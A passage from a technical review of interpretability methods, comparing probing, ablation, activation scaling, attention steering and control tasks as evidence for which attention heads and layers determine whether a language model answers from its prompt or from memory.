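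In one experiment, they replaced the embeddings of the question's subject with zeros, then restored the model's normal activations at one place at a time. If the answer and the probe depend on the same places, each restoration should bring both back by the same proportion:

(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_normal − m_damaged) = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_normal − p_damaged)

Here m is the probability of the correct answer's first token and p is the probe's output. If restoring one activation brings m halfway back to normal, p should also come halfway back. For most questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variance in m. In 403 of 414 cases, it did significantly better than with the activations' places shuffled. Teplica and colleagues left out questions where the model gave the correct token a probability of 5% or less, so the result provides little evidence about confident mistakes.

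They also zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time and checked whether the layers that mattered most to accuracy also affected the probe most. The match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it was often loose. The reported median share of variance explained was 0.33, although the values listed for individual combinations have a median of about 0.5. The value was negative in six combinations, meaning the prediction was worse than guessing the average.

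Ablating random sets of layers together, to allow for redundancy, gave a similar result. The estimated effects on accuracy and on the probe were significantly correlated in every case except one, but the share of variance explained ranged from 0.06 to 0.53.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that largely the same components produce the answer and the model's confidence in it. However, this overlap could arise because some layers matter to almost everything the model does. They acknowledge that zeroing an early or late MLP layer can leave a model unable to produce coherent language, which would disturb nearly any probe. Repeating the experiment with a probe for an unrelated property would show how much of the overlap is specific to confidence. The probes were also only moderately accurate. On the recall datasets, their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for correct and incorrect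 answers, ranged from 50% (chance) to 78%.

The most relevant exception for contextual retrieval came from questions that contained their own answer, such as "Who owns Google Street View?" Restoring the activations at the token "Google" often made the answer "Google" less probable, but raised the probe's confidence. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may have heads that suppress copying from the question. The same activations can have opposite effects on the probe's confidence and the answer's probability, even when both mostly depend on the same components.

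These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Palit and colleagues. A layer contains thousands of features, so a probe and an answer can both depend on the same layer but use different features in it. The probed properties also differ, since a model's confidence in an answer is closely tied to producing that answer, while the toxicity of a text need not be. For a source probe, one would have to compare individual heads or features on prompts that require retrieval, because ablating whole layers could make two separate mechanisms look like one.

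## Amplifying activations and measuring token probability

An experimenter can amplify a component's contribution, rather than remove it as in ablation, and check whether the answer becomes more probable. If a probe has identified heads that carry "firefighter" to the end of the prompt, amplifying those heads should raise the probability of "firefighter" relative to "boxer".

### Three ways to amplify

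The simplest operation multiplies a head's output h by a factor s:

h′ = s · h

The model runs normally at s = 1, and setting s = 0 ablates the head. Multiplying by a factor above 1 amplifies whatever the head writes on the current prompt, which may be "firefighter" on one prompt and "Lima" on the next. Negative factors reverse the head's output, so it counts against the tokens it normally supports.

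Alternatively, the experimenter adds a multiple of a fixed direction v, often a probe direction:

h′ = h + α · v

The added vector is the same on every prompt, so a direction that means "from the prompt" cannot itself encode "firefighter" or "Lima". It can raise the probability of the right word only if later components respond to it by giving more weight to the text of the prompt.

It is also possible to leave the head's value and output matrices alone and change where the head attends. Let π be the total attention that a head pays to some chosen tokens, such as the word "firefighter". Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, use a formula called split-softmax, which changes this total to π^τ:

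new weight of a chosen token = old weight · π^τ / π

new weight of any other token = old weight · (1 − π^τ) / (1 − π)

The weights still add up to one. Attention to the chosen tokens rises when τ is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. For example, a head that gave them 0.2 of its attention gives them 0.62 when τ is 0.3. Forcing retrieval heads to copy poem titles was an extreme case of this operation. In both cases, the experimenter has to know in advance which tokens matter.

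### What to measure

Suppose again that "firefighter" and "boxer" are the only candidates and that "firefighter" trails by one logit, which gives it a probability of 27%. One head contributes 0.8 to the difference between the two logits, in favour of "firefighter". If the experimenter multiplies its output by s, then

difference = −1 + 0.8 · (s − 1)

| Factor s | Logit difference | Probability of "firefighter" |
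|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 1 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 3 | +0.6 | 65% |

A probe might read the source of the answer equally well from a second head that writes nothing towards either token. Doubling or tripling that head's output would leave the probability at 27%. The probe's accuracy does not show this difference between the two heads.

The table covers only the head's direct contribution. In a real model, later layers also receive the amplified output, and they may turn it into further evidence for either answer or cancel part of it. Strongly amplifying a head also makes the residual stream longer, so the normalisation before the unembedding shrinks every component's contribution to the logits. If the experimenter amplifies the second head until the stream is twice as long, the difference shrinks from −1 to −0.5, and the probability of "firefighter" rises from 27% to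 38%, although the head added nothing in its favour. This rescaling alone cannot put "firefighter" ahead, because it cannot change the sign of the difference.

A rise in probability is therefore weak evidence by itself. The logit difference is more informative because it compares the two answers, but it can improve even as a third token becomes more likely than both. The share of prompts on which the answer changes is closest to what a user would notice, but it misses smaller effects, such as that of the doubled head in the table. Experimenters also need to measure side effects, often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move away from their normal values.

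Amplifying a matched set of random heads would expose the normalisation effect, because this also lengthens the residual stream vector and shrinks the difference. Repeating the intervention on prompts that require no retrieval also helps. If the original heads still raise the probability of "firefighter" on those prompts, they are promoting the word rather than retrieving it.

### Adding a direction to heads chosen by a probe

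Inference-time intervention is the classic experiment in which a probe chose the heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model, answer more truthfully. They worked with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers and trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on validation data. They then shifted the K heads with the most accurate probes at every step of generation:

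h′ = h + α · σ · θ

Here θ is a direction for the head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, so α is measured in standard deviations. They chose K = 48 and α = 15 after searching over settings.

The comparison of directions used the best α found for each direction. The score in the table is the fraction of answers that were truthful multiplied by the fraction that were informative, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by always replying "I have no comment."

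| Direction | α | Score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference between class averages | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The probes were thus more useful for choosing heads than for supplying the direction. This is probably because a probe also puts weight on activations that only help it cancel noise, and pushing along those may not improve truthfulness. The same problem makes probe weights misleading as a ranking of heads. The random direction is a weaker control than it looks, because heads may vary less along it than along a truthful direction. The same α would then give a smaller push, and the low KL suggests that this happened.

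Li and colleagues also trained one probe on all the heads together. Its accuracy was 84.4%, slightly higher than the best single head's, but shifting the activations with its largest weights gave a score of 39.2% and a KL of 1.95. Shifting all heads gave only 35.4%. The main comparisons did not include shifting 48 random heads, so they show that shifting a limited selection of heads works better than shifting all of them, but not how much of the benefit came from selecting by probe accuracy.

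The test closest to parametric recall used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, which the model had to answer without a document. Li and colleagues compared the probability of the true answer with that of a plausible false one. With the directions from TruthfulQA, the true answer was the more probable of the two 51.3% of the time, up from 46.6%. The intervention changed the relative probability of the two answers, but it cannot have supplied the facts, because it adds the same vector to a given layer on every prompt. Li and colleagues point out that one could build the intervention permanently into the model's weights. They do not claim to understand what it does to the model's internal representations.

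### Multiplying heads chosen by other methods

The prompts closest to the Tyson example come from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). Each prompt states a false capital, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital. The researchers did not use a probe. On 200 such prompts, they calculated each head's direct contribution to the logit difference between the two cities. From the heads that consistently favoured either the true capital or the false one, they kept the one "memory head" and the one "in-context head" that had the strongest effects when scaled.

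They tested both heads in Pythia-1.4b on all 62,992 combinations of country and false capital. The unmodified model gave the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised one 43% of the time. Multiplying the memory head by −0.7 raised the first figure to 86.2% and lowered the second to 4%. Amplifying either head had a much smaller effect. Amplifying the memory head raised memorised answers only to 50%, and amplifying the in-context head raised in-context answers by 12%, with little benefit when the city in the prompt was well known.

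The large effect therefore came from reversing a head's contribution. Changing the factor from 1 to −0.7 subtracts 1.7 times that contribution, whereas ablation subtracts it once, and a head that normally makes "Warsaw" more likely now makes it less likely. The 86.2% figure shows how much control one head can give an experimenter, but it probably overstates how much the model depends on that head in normal operation.

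The name "memory head" is also too broad. Yu and colleagues applied the same factors to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, and found that both in-context and memorised answers became rarer while invalid ones became more common. They also examined the memory head's weights and found that it mostly promotes words related to geography, so it might not influence whether a model calls Mike Tyson a boxer.

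Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, did not pick components in advance. They attached an adjustable number α to the activation at every layer and token position, and let an optimiser set all of these numbers together:

h′ = h · (1 + β · α)

The intervention should make the correct answer more likely than the wrong one when β = 1, and less likely when β = −1. The optimiser balanced this aim, called effectiveness, against two others. Faithfulness requires a small KL divergence from the normal model, so that unrelated tokens keep their probabilities. Minimality penalises the absolute values of the numbers, so that most end up near zero.

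They tested the method on false capitals and on a task that asks which of two people received an object, and compared it with adding an optimised vector at each position. For GPT-2 XL and a 19-token prompt, scaling uses one number per layer and position, or 912 in total, while adding vectors uses 1,459,200. Scaling balanced effectiveness and faithfulness about as well while changing fewer places. The added vectors did better on the training prompts but lost much of that advantage on new ones. Making existing activations stronger or weaker was therefore enough to change the answer on these simple tasks, without adding a new direction.

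Two later methods choose heads by their outputs. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent a concept as a vector, here a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and select the heads whose outputs are closest to it in direction. For the concept "French", they selected five heads in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. The model normally answered 85.35% of 3,188 French questions in French. Multiplying the five heads' outputs by −1 reduced this to 1.66%, and the model mostly switched to English for the rest.

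For the concept "San Francisco", the model was asked to name five Californian cities. With a factor of −1, its list included New York, London and Chicago. With a factor of 10,000, it named Los Angeles and then repeated San Francisco four times. At that strength, the output of the selected heads must be far larger than the rest of the residual stream, so the later layers receive little else after normalisation. The repetition confirms what the heads write to the stream, but it is not evidence that the model needs them to recall San Francisco in an ordinary answer. The list produced with a factor of −1 is only a single example.

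In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) start from a list of words, such as country names. They try to rebuild each head's outputs from those words' rows in the unembedding matrix, adding the most useful row at each step. They count heads whose outputs vary mostly along these rows as specialists. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, reversing eight of Mistral-7B's heads noticeably lowered its score on questions whose answer is a country, and lowered it less on other questions. Reversing heads selected with the logit lens lowered both scores equally.

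The controls in this study are stricter than most. The researchers drew ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and none in common with it. Reversing these random sets had no significant effect on TriviaQA. But the researchers tested amplification only on image captions. Multiplying 32 selected heads by 5 increased the number of words for colours, feelings or quantities by more than 60%, with little loss of caption quality. In one example with 16 heads, "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "a black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater". This is good evidence that the heads promote colour words in general, but retrieval would require them to promote the particular word that the prompt supports.

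### Raising attention to the answer

Changing attention avoids this problem because the head's output still depends on the tokens it attends to. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a question with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Again without a probe, they ranked the model's 672 heads by how much each attended to that document while the model was answering, and called the top ones contextual heads.

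Without intervention, the model answered 59% of the questions correctly. Applying split-softmax to the top 20 heads at τ = 0.1 raised accuracy to 91.6%. Reducing these heads' attention to the document to near zero lowered accuracy to 32%, not far above the 27.6% the model scored without the right document. At the milder setting of τ = 0.3, applying split-softmax to up to 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3%, and applying it to 50 random heads reduced accuracy. Expanding the contextual set to 600 heads at τ = 0.1 also made accuracy lower than with no intervention.

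The 91.6% is higher than the 84.7% the model achieved when it received only the right document, so the intervention did more than remove distractions. On average, 0.21 of the top head's attention went to the right document when 20 documents were present, and 0.56 when it was alone. With τ = 0.1, a head that starts at 0.21 ends at 0.86, well above the 0.56 average. The experiment shows that amplifying these heads can help the model produce the answer, but it is less informative about how much of the model's normal accuracy they account for.

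Split-softmax also gives the model help that it would not have in practice, since the experimenter points out the right document. To do without this label, Zhu and colleagues trained two "focus directions" for each head and added them to its queries Q and keys K:

attention weights = softmax((Q + α · d_Q)(K + α · d_K)ᵀ / √F)

Here F is the length of the query and key vectors. Training adjusted d_Q and d_K to maximise attention to the right document, but at test time the same two vectors were applied to every token. The best setting raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%. Most of the extra attention came from the first tokens of the prompt, which tend to receive attention when no other token is relevant to the head, so the irrelevant documents lost almost none. The gap between 67.1% and 91.6% suggests that much of the larger gain depended on the label.

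In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) applied the attention method to the choice between answering from the prompt and answering from memory. They selected components by activation patching, using two sets of prompts. In the first set, the passage gave a plausible false answer, such as New York instead of Seattle as the home of the Space Needle, and the model followed the passage. In the second, a meaningless replacement such as a dash took the place of the true answer, and the model answered from memory. For each set, they patched in activations from a corrupted prompt, one component at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

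About ten heads were enough to account for answers from the passage. Answers from memory needed more than 30 heads and depended more on MLPs. As a check, the researchers ablated the passage circuit on three standard question-answering datasets, and accuracy fell more than when they ablated a random circuit.

They then took the prompts that the model had answered from memory and tried to make it use the passage instead. Raising attention to the replacement word, in the attention layers that mattered most for the passage circuit, succeeded on 92% of the questions. Setting the most important memory MLPs to their average outputs succeeded on 68%. Basu and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the two circuits are distinct. But an intervention that makes a model give a dash as the answer to a question about a city has overridden whatever normally stops it from copying nonsense. The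 most important comparison here would be with the same increase in attention in randomly chosen layers.

They also found that, even when the model answered from memory, a head that usually locates the answer in the passage still attended strongly to the replacement word. A probe on that head's attention could find the word's position, but it would not reveal that the model was about to answer "Seattle".

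### Why a successful push can mislead

Amplifying a feature can make it decisive even if it normally hardly matters. Suppose that moving an activation by one unit along a probe direction raises the logit of "firefighter" by 0.05 relative to "boxer", and that the activation varies by 2 units along this direction on ordinary prompts. The feature then normally changes the logit difference by 0.1, which would raise the probability of choosing "firefighter" over "boxer" from 27% to 29%. Moving the activation by 60 units adds 3 to the difference and raises the probability from 27% to 88%, so the direction passes the amplification test even though it almost never decides an answer on ordinary prompts.

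Amplification can push activations far outside their ordinary range. Inference-time intervention shifted 48 heads by 15 or 20 standard deviations each, but if a head's activations are roughly normally distributed, nearly all ordinary ones lie within three standard deviations of the mean. A graph of the effect at many strengths is therefore more useful than the result at the best one. If the answer changes only at strengths far outside the ordinary range, amplifying the feature can control the model, but the model may not use the feature at all.

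The directions that work are also not unique. When Stoehr and colleagues fitted their added vectors several times, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, although the positions with the largest changes in length were more stable. At most one of these directions at a given place can be the one the model uses.

### Dormant pathways

Keeping a push within the ordinary range does not remove the problem completely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how patching can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Instead of replacing a whole activation, they patch along a single direction v of unit length. If h(A) and h(B) are a component's activations on two prompts, the patched activation for prompt B is

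h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B)) · v

For this to change the answer as intended, the activation along v has to differ between the prompts and be able to affect the output. The argument is that v can be the sum of two unrelated directions, each with only one of these properties. The activation along the first, a disconnected direction, differs between the prompts, but no later component uses it. The activation along the second, a dormant direction, would affect the output if it changed, but it stays the same on ordinary prompts.

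Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that returns its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), and output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (zero on every input), and the third carries the input to the output. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as it should be. But patching along the sum of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This patch has the right effect even though it doesn't change the third unit and acts through the dormant one.

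Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that certain heads send later heads the position of the name to avoid, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead disappeared and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

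| Target of the patch | Loss of lead | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Optimised direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP's activations removed almost half of the lead, even though replacing the activations entirely increased it slightly. Most of this effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, although that part cannot influence the output by itself. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space is disconnected, and an optimiser can find many such directions. The direction in the residual stream lost only a tenth of its effect in the corresponding test.

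In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations will generally vary along directions that later components ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the input to the output. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the connected part in the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the genuine direction.

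That calculation leaves the connected part shorter than unit length, although the patching formula requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling removes the discrepancy and the output becomes 5. The same happens with the misleading direction, because the toy network has a single output and both connected parts point the same way. Both directions pass the test with rescaling and show a large loss without it. Their broader point still holds for this example, because the test does not distinguish a genuine direction from a misleading one.

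They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The model completes the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and the patch changed only 4.2% of its answers, whereas their own method often changes around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as the better measure. The correct name leads by about 3.5 logits on average, so a loss of 46.7% is about 1.6 logits. A loss of that size rarely changes an answer, but three components with the same effect would together change it.

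The two sides disagree partly about what a patch should establish. Wu and colleagues consider a direction that controls the output to be a fact about the network, whether or not the pathway is normally active. For anyone who wants to know which components retrieve an answer, it matters more that ordinary changes in the whole MLP's activations did not move the answer towards the other name. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that always cancel out. They find this implausible because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

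Later work has measured how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and influences behaviour under an intervention. Such activity can be harmless, but it is "pernicious" if it leads to false claims about the natural mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted silent pathways in language models to show which interventions relied on them. On a gender task, when the planted pathways involved identifiable units, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search worked mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range.

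This is reassuring about patching in ordinary models, but the measure is taken on individual units, and a dormant direction spread thinly over many units might not push any one of them out of its range. The result also doesn't cover strong amplification. Adding a large multiple of a direction moves the activation along both its disconnected and dormant parts, so it can activate the dormant part without needing the disconnected one. Multiplying a head's output is safer in this respect, because if the output is zero along a direction, it stays zero whatever the factor.

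### Why a failed push can mislead

Later layers can undo an intervention. After ablation, backup heads may restore much of the lost support for an answer, and similar compensation can counteract amplification. In the example with "firefighter" and "boxer", doubling the head adds 0.8 to the logit difference directly. If later heads respond by removing 0.6, the probability rises only from 27% to 31%, and the head's contribution appears to be 0.2 instead of 0.8.

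Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) observed a push fading in this way in *Stories in Space*. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes on the residual stream predicted the ratings well, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But adding the happiness probe's direction at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the push, though clearly visible at the layer where they made it, disappeared within a few layers. When they pushed at about seven neighbouring layers at once, the effect lasted to the output.

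A single layer was enough when the direction was the difference between class averages, so the first failure did not mean that the model did not use its representation of happiness at that depth. Their choice of layer may have contributed to that failure, since they picked one where the probes were accurate, and the best layer for reading a property is not necessarily the best one for changing it.

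Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. Another explanation is that the probe's direction included components that do not represent happiness in later layers. The push may remain in the residual stream but barely register on the next layer's probe, which has its own direction. The success with seven layers does not distinguish between these explanations, because repeating the push also increases its total size. To separate them, one could follow the original direction through the later layers and identify which heads or MLPs write in the opposite direction. For a retrieval head, one would measure both its direct contribution to the answer's logit and the total change in that logit. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that later layers are compensating.

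## Why a probe can find information the model does not use

Amplifying the heads that a probe selected can also fail simply because the model does not use the information they carry. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would follow the user's instruction or the system prompt's when the two conflicted. It notes that an accurate probe is unsurprising, since a model that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other must represent the difference internally. The same applies to a model that sometimes answers "firefighter" and sometimes "boxer". But the probe may have found something other than the difference that decides the answer. It may have computed the property itself, or read something that the model represents but does not need. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may rely on a different feature that correlates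 with the right one.

### The probe does the work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Such a probe might succeed because ELMo represents the word's role in the sentence. But it might also succeed because the activations identify the word as "dog" and the probe has memorised that "dog" is usually a noun.

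To measure memorisation, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No rule of language predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
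|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but more than 20 points better on the random ones, so the large network's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

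A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

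I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given R. An ideal probe has an average log loss of H(T | R), and any other probe has a higher loss. Subtracting a probe's loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R contains about the label, and better probes give tighter bounds. On this view, researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because learning a language involves a lot of it.

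They prove that, if no two texts produce the same activations, a perfect probe under their definition would measure something about language and nothing about the model. A model computes its activations from the text, so the activations cannot contain more information about a property than the text does. When every text produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the text.

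The problem is even clearer with source attribution. If a model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines both the answer and how the model arrives at it. A powerful enough probe could work out the answer's source from the prompt's embeddings by simulating the model's layers. It would succeed before the first layer had run, and so before the model had retrieved anything.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, and that this ease needs a more rigorous definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one measure, the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe adds to the message's length, so it scores better only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than it adds.

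As an alternative to control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues also proposed comparing the information in the activations with what remains after a function has removed the context. Belinkov reports that a later paper, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in practice.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a different problem with control tasks. Its prompting method got 74% of random tags right, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers lends this doubt some support, since a representation that makes words easy to identify would help any probe memorise their tags.

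Researchers still use control tasks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on models that had learned formal tasks such as parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. The parity probes trained on real labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

A control is only useful if it lets a probe use the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main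 analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they were not just detecting position.

Designing a control for source attribution is harder. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. On AttriWiki, giving each article a random label would be uninformative, because no article appears in both the training and test sets, so every probe would score at chance. Giving each kind of fact a random label, such as "prompt" for all birthplaces and "weights" for all capitals, would be more informative. A probe that predicted these labels on new articles would be able to recognise kinds of fact, and might be doing so on the real task too.

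The AttriWiki results also bear on the dispute over complex probes. Pimentel and colleagues' rule would favour the small neural network over the linear probe because the network scored slightly higher on ordinary passages, but it did much worse on decoys. Mutual information depends on the collection of texts used to calculate it, so the best probe on one collection can be a poor guide to the model's behaviour on another.

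### Properties the model did not need

Even a simple, selective probe may find a property that is irrelevant to the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models on a dataset in which every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained other models on an ordinary dataset of the same size, then trained probes on both groups to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

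Chance was 50%. For one type of recurrent network, the probe was 80.4% accurate when the network had ordinary training and 78.4% accurate when it was trained on the past tense alone. For a simpler model that adds up word vectors, the figures were 82.4% and 82.2%. Probing for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results. Memorising verbs could not explain the probe's accuracy, because the verbs in its test sentences did not occur in its training sentences.

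They also ran a more artificial experiment. A model had to decide whether two strings of letters, each starting with "a" or "b", began with the same letter. The researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe still detected the "c" far more often than chance. It did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that models with spare capacity keep more irrelevant information.

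These networks are older and much smaller than current language models, and each had a single narrow task. Few properties of a text are clearly useless to a language model, because nearly anything about a text helps to predict some token. Tense, for example, helps to predict the next verb. A narrower point still applies to language models, which may represent information that they need elsewhere but not for the answer under study.

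For instance, a head could copy "firefighter" to the end of the prompt for use in a later sentence about Tyson's work, while other heads determine the next token. A probe on that head would find the answer, but ablating the head would not change the next token.

### What earlier steps leave behind

Much of the tense information in Ravichander and colleagues' models came from their pretrained word vectors. When one of the recurrent networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, the probe scored nearly as well on a network trained only on the past tense as on one with ordinary training (63.1% against 63.8%), so the word vectors do not fully explain the result.

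Pimentel and colleagues found something similar when they compared activations from BERT, an early transformer, with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always less than 9% of the original uncertainty about the part of speech. In the other six languages, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, so those estimates reflect the limits of the probes. A probe on a late layer may therefore be reading information that was already in the input.

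In a transformer, old information persists because components only add to the residual stream. If x(l) is the stream after layer l and w is a probe direction, then

w·x(final) = w·x(l) + w·(everything that later layers add)

If later layers write nothing along w, a probe gets the same reading at the final layer as at layer l, even if no component has used the information for many layers. Barez and colleagues give such leftovers as an example of information a model can encode and never access again.

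In one case, the architecture guarantees that information a probe can find has no effect on the prediction. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the final position alone. A probe on the stream at "firefighter", earlier in the prompt, could still identify Tyson's occupation perfectly, but that stream can no longer influence the prediction.

Brink and colleagues' main probe reads activations at the first token of the answer. The model computes these activations only after it has chosen that token, so they can influence the rest of the answer but not that choice. This is not a problem if the goal is only to label an answer's source afterwards. But a search for retrieval heads based on these activations could return heads that detect a match between the answer and a word in the prompt, and miss the heads that retrieved the answer.

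Probing at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem, but information the model has finished using can remain there too. In Variengien and Winsor's experiment on Pythia-2.8b, the residual stream at that position held the finished answer after layer 27. A probe on a later layer might still be able to read what the question asked for, even though the model had already found the answer.

### A correlated feature

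Suppose a dataset labels each prompt y = +1 if the passage contains the answer and y = −1 if the model has to recall it. Two heads each write one number:

x₁ = y + noise with a standard deviation of 1

x₂ = y + noise with a standard deviation of 0.5

Two heads write signals, x₁ and x₂, whose noise is independent. Later layers read only x₁ and copy from the passage when x₁ is positive. The second head responds to the wording of the passage, and no later component reads its output, x₂.

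The best linear probe divides the difference between the two class averages by the variance of the noise. This gives 2 / 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2 / 0.25 = 8 for x₂, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 4:

score = x₁ + 4x₂

The score averages +5 or −5, depending on the label. Its standard deviation is √(1² + 4² · 0.5²) = √5, or about 2.24, so the average lies 2.24 standard deviations from zero. If the noise is normally distributed, the probe is right 98.7% of the time. The table shows the effect of setting one of the numbers to zero.

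| Intervention | Probe accuracy | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | Normal |
| Set x₂ to zero | 84.1% | Unchanged |
| Set x₁ to zero | 97.7% | No longer depends on the label |

Erasing x₂ makes the probe err about twelve times as often and lowers its average score from 5 to 1, but has no effect on the model. Erasing x₁ removes the only signal the model uses but hardly affects the probe. Ranking the heads by their weights would therefore put the wrong one first. Training a separate probe on each head would produce the same wrong ranking, since a probe on x₂ alone is 97.7% accurate and one on x₁ alone is 84.1% accurate.

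The general formula for the best probe, given in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), is

w = Σ⁻¹ · Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The formula is optimal if the activations are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes. A difference-of-means direction uses Δμ alone. In the example, Δμ is (2, 2), so both heads get the same weight, and accuracy falls only to 96.3%. Equal weights correctly reflect that both heads carry the signal equally strongly. They still do not reveal that the model reads only one of them.

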